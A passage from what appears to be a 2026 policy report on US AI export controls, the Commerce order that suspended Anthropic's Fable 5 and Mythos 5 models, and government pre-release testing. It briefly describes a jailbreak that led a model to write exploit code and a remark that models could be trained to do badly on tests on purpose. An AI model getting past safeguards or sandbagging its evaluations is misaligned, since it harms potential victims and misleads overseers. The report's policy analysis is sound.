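The rule counts "linked data centers" together so that operators can't avoid the licence requirement by dividing a large customer between them. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Suppose Birch, the invented data-centre company, runs two sites in Japan and rents 400 H100s at each to a developer from Shenzhen. If the sites are linked, they supply 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP, and Birch needs a licence. If they are truly separate, each supplies about 6.3 million and Birch doesn't need one. The rule presumably treats separate sites differently because they are much less useful for one large training run, though they would work almost as well for many small jobs, such as answering customers' questions.

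**When customers change.** Suppose instead that Birch bought its chips to serve Japanese universities, and the Shenzhen developer became a customer two years later. Alder, which sold the chips, did nothing wrong. Birch is the one making the change, so it must get a licence before the new customer's share passes the limit. Data centres must also check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly, because a developer registered in Singapore may have a parent company in Beijing.

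Data centres that were already supplying such customers above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy next year's chips. It matters less to an operator that has all the chips it needs, though that operator would still risk the ordinary penalties for a violation.

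Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if someone in the supply chain reports them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore keep building without licences, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for each shipment. The US government has also warned other countries that it may restrict imports from them or tighten chip licensing if they tolerate evasion.

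Officials worry that chips are being diverted, and in 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, over whether this had happened to Nvidia chips. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025; the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation and has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia, EconoTimes reports.

**Chip factories.** Foundries and chip-packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled AI chip. A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to rebut this presumption, which depend on whether the government has approved or authorised the chip's designer or the packaging company. The November rule removes some of these options for designers in countries subject to a licence requirement. Without these rules, a Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's chips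 could design a comparable one and have it made in Taiwan.

### Reasons and objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives military and intelligence reasons for the November rule, arguing that large amounts of compute let a rival train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. It also presents the data-centre licence as a logical extension of the shipping rules, since forbidding a company to own a chip makes little sense if the company can use the same chip remotely.

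That argument is sound within limits, but it is hard to reconcile with the January rule. A Chinese company can apply for a licence to install thousands of H200s at home, where American officials would struggle to inspect them, yet a data centre in Japan that rents 800 of them to the same company also needs a licence. The best defence is that both rules let the government decide case by case, though this means the policy's strictness depends on the officials deciding.

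Companies are likely to object to the rule's uncertainty and cost. Morrison Foerster names the 12,000,000 limit and the way operators must add up linked sites as key issues on which industry should consider sending comments. A company with data centres in several countries may have to serve Chinese customers from separate equipment and lose some of the efficiency of a shared network. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about older data centres that served Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Objections from operators would be understandable, because for seventeen years the bureau's published opinion was that renting out computing power was not an export.

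The rule is an "interim final rule", which means it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the 2018 act allows such rules and that agencies often reserve them for emergencies. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan.

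### Deals with the Gulf states

Some of the largest foreign buyers are in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Exports of advanced chips to both countries have required licences since the 2023 update, so the American government can set terms for each large sale, and it has done so mostly in private.

Microsoft made the first important arrangement in April 2024, when it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The two companies also announced an assurance agreement, which they had worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. In it they committed to follow American and international rules on trade, security, business integrity and "responsible AI". The commitment on responsible AI is the closest any of the Gulf arrangements comes to a safety duty. But the companies announced the agreement without publishing its text, and the phrase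 could mean anything from serious testing to a statement of principles.

In May 2025 the two governments announced a much larger plan, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that is eventually meant to draw five gigawatts of power. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement did not set out these requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are or whether anyone enforces them. The Diffusion Rule had many faults, but its conditions were public, so a company could read them before deciding whether to accept them.

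The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by Executive Order 14320 in July 2025, is meant to make such sales routine. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government supports the proposals it selects with financing and diplomacy. Each package must include measures to secure the models and systems, and the companies must comply with export controls. The order does not require tests of what the models can do.

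This effort to sell now competes with calls for tighter restrictions. EconoTimes reports that the day after the November rule took effect, Trump told a White House briefing that the United States was keeping data centres from going abroad because, he said, China would end up with every one. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that moved them abroad, but gave no details and added that he had not yet briefed his own officials. Taken literally, his statement would end the Gulf projects and the export programme, though no written rule goes nearly that far.

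### Cloud customers and bills in Congress

The November rule covers only exports and changes of use abroad, so it does not apply to a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company. On 12 November, four days before the bureau released the rule, a group of senators urged Commerce to deal with several problems, including the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

An older proposal would at least let the government find out who such customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, verify the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks do. These companies would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks originated in an order Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term, and the training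 reports in Biden's Executive Order 14110. The rule was still only a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order, which left the training reports without their original mandate. Those reports would have been unusually useful because a cloud provider can see a large training job while it is running, whereas an export licence is usually granted long before.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), would give the bureau explicit power to license remote access to chips as well as their movement. The November rule does part of this without new legislation by treating a change of customers as a change in the use of the chip. The bill would matter a great deal if a court rejected that reasoning. It could also reach services that involve no new transfer of hardware.

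To address smuggling, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. Sellers would have to tell the bureau if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere it should not be. The existing rules depend on what sellers and data centres know about their customers. A location check would also show them where a chip is, but not who is logging in to it.

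A 2025 rule would also apply the controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, so that a listed company could not buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The government suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### Who owes which duty

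| Who owes it | What it must do | Kind of duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Get a licence, or refuse the sale, for embargoed countries, the Gulf states, the five added countries and others on the control list | Access | In force |
| Chip seller or other supplier | Report exempt deliveries to American-owned companies in the five added countries | Reporting | In force |
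| Seller of H200-class chips to China | Put American orders first; stay under half of US shipments | Access | In force since January 2026 |
| Seller of H200-class chips to China | Supply chip data, laboratory results and a list of remote users | Reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| Buyer of those chips in China | Guard the site and screen remote users | Security, access | Condition of the licence |
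| Data centre abroad | Check who owns its customers; get a licence above 12,000,000 TPP | Access | In force; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |
| Foundry or chip packager | Presume that an advanced processor is controlled unless an approved route shows otherwise | Access | In force, with fewer routes since November |
| G42 and Humain | Meet unpublished conditions | Security, reporting | Condition of the 2025 approvals |
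| American cloud provider | Verify foreign customers; report some training runs | Reporting | Proposed in January 2024 |
| Chip seller | Verify chip locations; report diversion | Security, reporting | Bill introduced in May 2025 |

The duties mainly concern access because export law was designed to control who may have something. They affect Chinese developers most, mainly by limiting how much compute they can buy or rent. None of the duties in the table applies to an American developer that trains on chips in Texas, however dangerous its model.

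That changes when American developers expand abroad. OpenAI is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, whose chips need American licences, and the government could in principle make its approval depend on how OpenAI tests the models it runs there. OpenAI is a frontier developer with a direct interest in the licence, so the government would not have to rely on Alder passing a clause to Birch and Birch passing it to Cedar. The published conditions for the campus, however, concern security and reporting.

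## Can export law be used to restrict an AI model itself?

An AI model is harder for customs officers to stop than a crate of chips because it is a file that anyone can copy. Most users also never receive the file; they send questions over the internet and get answers back. The US government has tried to control both the file and its use. In January 2025 it put the weights of some models on its export control list, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. Neither restriction is still in force.

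### The classification for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) added model weights to the control list under classification number 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. The rule required a developer to get a licence to send such weights to any country. Officials would presume refusal unless the recipient was a company from the United States or one of eighteen close allies. A company from those countries could receive weights without a licence if it kept them out of embargoed countries and stored them securely.

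The storage standards were strict. The weights had to sit on machines that held no other organisation's data, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to them. If the weights could leak out within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, that means any connection faster than

10^12 bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes a second,

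which is slower than most home internet connections.

Unlike the thresholds in the European and state laws, this one could rise automatically. The bureau exempted any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. If someone published a model whose abilities took 3 × 10^26 operations to reach, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence, since a rival could download an equally good model. The classification also applied abroad. If Cedar, the invented developer, had trained a large closed model on American chips in Birch's foreign data centre, it would have needed an American licence to export its own weights.

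But 4E091 did not restrict customers who only used a model, because they never received the weights. It also exempted the permanent, regular employees of American and allied companies, so a French engineer could work on an American developer's weights in San Francisco without a licence.

No developer had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, because the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect in 2026, although several lawyers have written that the government rescinded it in May 2025. The remote-access rule of November 2026 removed 4E091, as Morrison Foerster reports, and did not replace it with another classification for models.

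### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary government access to new models. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick's order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had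 about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the order. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

The order applied only to foreigners, but the deemed-export rule helps explain why the shutdown was general. A company can roughly enforce an ordinary export ban by refusing connections from abroad. Under the deemed-export rule, however, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers people on work or student visas but not permanent residents.

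Lutnick applied this idea to the use of a model. Under his reading, if forty people at a Chicago law office use Fable 5 and one of them is a Canadian on a work visa, Anthropic exports the model to Canada without a licence when she types in a question. Her question comes from the same building as her colleagues' questions, perhaps through the same account. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and any mistake could lead to a penalty. It could comply immediately only by blocking all forty users.

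The order also did not cover dangerous users who were American. If Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship, it could have kept selling an unchanged Fable 5 to every citizen in the country, including criminals. Export law was a poor fit for a weakness in a model's safeguards, which Americans can exploit as easily as anyone else.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls.

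Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it was the less guarded model. Lutnick could name the organisations that would get Mythos 5, which is the kind of decision export licensing was designed for. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so officials who wanted to make it safer had to ask for changes to its safeguards.

### How serious was the weakness?

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its compute providers, had found a jailbreak (a way to bypass safeguards) for Fable 5. They got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

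*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He linked the jailbreak to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

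Anthropic gave a very different account on the evening of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter contained no specifics and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that almost no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but as part of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

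Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) provided more evidence, after the company had spent two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 50 security leaders had already argued in an open letter that the models were not uniquely capable of finding and exploiting flaws, according to Virginia Business.

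Anthropic has the better evidence on what Amazon's researchers obtained. Its claim is specific, other laboratories can check it, and the government has not published the evaluation that Kessler described. But officials may still have been right to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and that Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. A small weakness in those safeguards could have been the first sign of a larger one. Anthropic says nobody has found a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It also says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation called its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it is the only public source for their opinion. In both statements, Anthropic leaves unanswered Sacks's charge that it refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

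### The legal argument

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public comment or publication. Kessler told the committee that these letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review applications for export licences.

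The bureau has sent many such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the letter became public, Brian Egan considered the use of this power unremarkable but its breadth unprecedented. Earlier letters concerned particular buyers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world. Egan also thought it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the decision was connected with the Pentagon's earlier dispute with the company.

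The government has a respectable case that the export statute allows it to restrict an AI model. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, stopping access before examining the technical merits was cautious. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework "at least a facially plausible" one.

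The military-intelligence regulation applies only to a defined set of countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. It could support a ban on access from Moscow, but it is hard to see how it could support a licence requirement for a Canadian in Chicago. Mayer Brown adds that export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item. The provision on emerging technologies isn't limited to particular countries, so it is probably the stronger basis for a worldwide rule, but the government would still have to show that using a model counts as exporting it.

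Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control when customers use a model remotely: the model's weights, its answers, and general access to it. Weights are the easiest to fit within export law because they are the technology itself, but these customers never receive them. A model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build something already controlled, such as tools for cyberattacks. General access is much harder to fit, since most answers contain no such information.

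The bureau's past positions make this even harder. Its opinions that renting out computing power is not an export also covered cloud software, as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release of it. Users of Fable 5 don't see its weights or code.

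The essay expects the government to reply that a customer can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which takes a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that an engineer can, with enough effort, reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. This is a good answer based on the text of the rule. In practice, distillation may well be a more serious danger than reconstructing source code, but that danger would justify limits on customers who send suspicious numbers of questions far better than a ban on one Canadian who sends a few.

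Two other steps in 2026 fit the narrower reading. In January, five months before the order, the House voted for the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that members thought the bureau lacked power over remote access. The bureau's November rule on rented chips did not call the rental an export.

Export rules exempt published software, and a separate law on economic sanctions exempts "informational materials". According to the Harvard essay, both exemptions broadly reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The exemption for published software seems a weak defence here, because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 and kept the weights secret. It is easier to argue that the model's answers are informational materials, but that exemption belongs to the sanctions law, which Lutnick did not cite.

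Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports its argument that no existing classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also raised the argument about informational materials. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on any of these arguments.

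Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions against assuming that the government would have lost, since judges tend to give it leeway on national security. The government's claim to control all access still looks like the weakest part of its case. Though legally doubtful, the order had kept two models offline for eighteen days and brought Anthropic to the negotiating table by the time Lutnick withdrew it, a week after Legion sued.

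### What Anthropic agreed to do

Lutnick named three commitments in his letter of 30 June, and Anthropic set out four broader ones in its announcement the same day. The table lists them all.

| What Anthropic agreed to do | Where it appears | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Proactively detect and address security risks | Lutnick's letter | Safety |
| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Lutnick's letter | Depends on the standards |
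| Inform the government of malicious activity | Lutnick's letter | Reporting |
| Give government testers early access to certain new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Anthropic's announcement | Access, in support of safety |
| Investigate significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly, tell the government, and share new safeguards for testing | Anthropic's announcement | Safety, reporting |
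| Share threat reports before publication and join a government clearinghouse for software flaws | Anthropic's announcement | Reporting |
| Provide teams, expertise and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research | Anthropic's announcement | Access |
| Work towards a shared, voluntary security and testing standard for the industry | Anthropic's announcement | Depends on the standard |

Some of these are loose safety duties. The promise to address security risks sets no test for models to pass, no acceptable level of risk and no deadline. Early access for testers is more concrete, but it applies only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not say who decides which models qualify. It also did not promise to hold back a model that does badly in testing. Spencer Fane's lawyers say the terms of the commitments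 in Lutnick's letter remain undisclosed, so the private terms may be stricter.

The clearest safety improvement came during the negotiations, when Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the original weakness exposed only capabilities that other models also have, this disruption to programmers' work has brought very little extra safety.

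Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Officials could use such a scale to give a published reason for acting or holding back, which Lutnick's letters did not provide.

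These commitments have more force than an ordinary promise because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments". According to Spencer Fane, he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to comply even with vague terms, since the government could again cut off its newest models in an afternoon. In one respect this arrangement is more effective than the chip licences, because the obligations fall directly on the company that trains the model rather than passing through a chain of sellers and data centres.

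### Does the case bind other developers?

The commitments bind only Anthropic, but the government has made clear that it could treat other developers the same way. Asked whether the bureau could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler told the House committee that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary a review before release can be after such a case. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and calls the directive the mandatory preclearance that the June executive order had disclaimed. That overstates the directive's legal effect, because other companies can still release models without permission. However, a company that has watched a competitor lose its main product for eighteen days may not feel free to refuse a government request.

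Members of both parties questioned this approach at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Anthropic also wants the rules written into regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers.

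The bureau could make its approach more regular without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish the technical features that concern it and put models with those features in a temporary category on the control list, so that developers would know in advance whether they were covered. A new classification for weights would have a firm legal basis, but like 4E091 it would not restrict remote customers. A classification for access would face the same objections as Lutnick's letter. Neither would give the bureau much control over foreign models such as Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests.

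## What do national AI institutes and security agencies ask of developers before a release?

National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, typically ask for access to a model before its public release, technical help from the developer's staff, and sometimes a copy with the safeguards switched off. The British and American institutes cannot force a developer to provide any of this. Leading developers were already giving early access voluntarily, mainly to these two institutes, when Anthropic promised under threat in June 2026 to show government testers some of its new models early.

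### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its institute in 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute, it is part of the science ministry and has no statutory right of access to models. The institute says that in roughly its first two years it studied the abilities of more than 30 frontier systems in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology.

Its testers want to know both what a model can do and how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes their tests of both on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. To measure ability, testers want the safeguards off, because when a guarded model refuses to write an attack, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards stopped it. To measure the safeguards, they need the version that customers will get.

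With a closed model, only the developer can supply the copy without safeguards. If it refuses, it faces no penalty, and the institute can still sign up on release day like any other customer. By then the public has the model too, and the testers have to get through the safeguards before they can measure the capabilities they block.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and has no power to ban a product. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial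 Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require test results to be published and did not include every frontier developer.

CAISI does not always need a developer's permission to test a model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. The institutes therefore depend most on developers' goodwill when they test closed models, which include the most capable ones.

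Several Asian governments also have institutes. Japan placed its institute in a public information-technology agency in 2024, and it has mostly published guides to testing. Singapore gave the job to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at a state-funded electronics laboratory, and India announced a network of universities and other partners in January 2025. None of these institutes approves releases. South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for its institute but leaves enforcement to the science minister.

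### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the other bodies lack. Suppose Cedar, the invented developer, sells a model in Europe that exceeds the AI Act's compute threshold, and does not want outsiders to examine it. British or American testers could only ask again. The AI Office could take the following steps.

1. It requests documents and information about the model, including Cedar's own test results.
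2. If these are not enough to judge whether Cedar is complying, or if officials suspect a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's normal interface or by other technical means, including the source code.
3. If the evaluation gives rise to serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require Cedar to reduce the risk. It can also require Cedar to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
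4. If Cedar refuses access, ignores a required measure or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it under the AI Act.

At the Act's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would pay a fine of €600 million. A fine that large makes refusal a serious business decision, even for a frontier developer.

However, these powers don't include approving models before release. Cedar assesses its own model and may then start selling it, and the Commission can intervene afterwards. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how readily it will do so. A developer that dislikes the terms can also keep a model off the European market, but it would lose its European customers.

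### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In the United States, President Trump gave security agencies the main role in pre-release review when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the National Security Agency, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role.

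Clause (a) creates a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn how its model scored.

This definition doesn't depend on compute, so a small model that hacks well can qualify. But because the clause covers only hacking, Cedar's model in the earlier example, which could help an amateur make a pathogen, would fall outside the order unless it also hacked well.

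**Clause (b)** describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that could receive such help.

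The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If Cedar plans to give its model to a group of banks on 31 March, government testers could start on 1 March at the earliest. Thirty days is a maximum, so Cedar could offer three days and still be taking part. The clause does not require Cedar to wait if the testers find something alarming.

**Clause (c)** states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Its protection is limited because it restricts only what officials may do under section 3, while section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. Lutnick therefore did not breach this clause when he used export law against Anthropic ten days later, though he may have contradicted the spirit of the order.

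The government also wants to use these models itself. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, the Congressional Research Service reports. The NSA is therefore assessing the hacking ability of models that its own staff may want to use for hacking. The order leaves it to the framework to limit what the agency can do with a model during the 30 days, and those limits matter a great deal to developers.

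| Who asks | What they ask for | Legal basis | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Early access and help with testing | Voluntary arrangement | No penalty |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Access before and after release | Voluntary agreement | No penalty |
| NSA and other US security agencies | Up to 30 days' access to covered models, and a say in who gets them next | Voluntary framework under an executive order | No penalty under the order |
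| EU AI Office | Information, access to the model, changes to it, or its withdrawal | AI Act | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The framework and the choice of partners

The White House seems to have started choosing partners before the framework was ready. Until the summer, Anthropic decided who could use its Mythos models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations got access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both lists of partners now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. According to other press reports, the White House had also asked OpenAI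 to limit access to GPT-5.6, while officials denied that the government approves releases.

The denial and the reports can both be accurate, because a government can veto names on a list of early users without vetoing the public release. Clause (b) openly provides for choosing partners together. But Anthropic was unlikely to test whether it could refuse these requests so soon after the export directive.

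The administration finished the framework by 3 August, roughly on schedule. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official who confirmed this did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reports the confirmation but does not describe the framework's contents. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day.

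The government had good reason to want such tests. In the preceding days, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face.

There are also good reasons to keep the benchmarks themselves secret. A published test would show attackers which abilities the NSA considers most useful, and developers could train their models to do well, or deliberately badly, on the exact questions. Neither reason applies to the rest of the framework. Without revealing any test questions, officials could say how long reviews usually take, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result.

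### Washington and the British testers

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

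A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) notes that the administration was then weighing the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models.

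The first of these reasons has some force. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American government software, every extra copy and group of users adds some risk until officials patch them. But the British institute is a small group of professional testers in an allied government, and a second team may well notice something the first missed. If the two teams tested in turn and the Americans used all 30 days, a developer in a hurry to release might leave the British only a few days or none.

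Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. The company said it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute and had no legal means of getting the model, acknowledged that his testers had not had access to it.

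By 11 October the US government was again letting American developers share models with the institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times based on the Telegraph's reporting. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This was a notable change of tone, since Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, but a task force cannot create an enforceable duty by announcing one.

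Neither the American request in September nor the British institute's requests were legally binding. Anthropic followed the American request over the British one, presumably because the American government can do far more to help or hurt it. Voluntary testing abroad therefore depends partly on the American government, which has no formal role in it.

### How two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy

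A month after the reversal, the British institute tested a pre-release copy of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and the institute published its results on 1 December.

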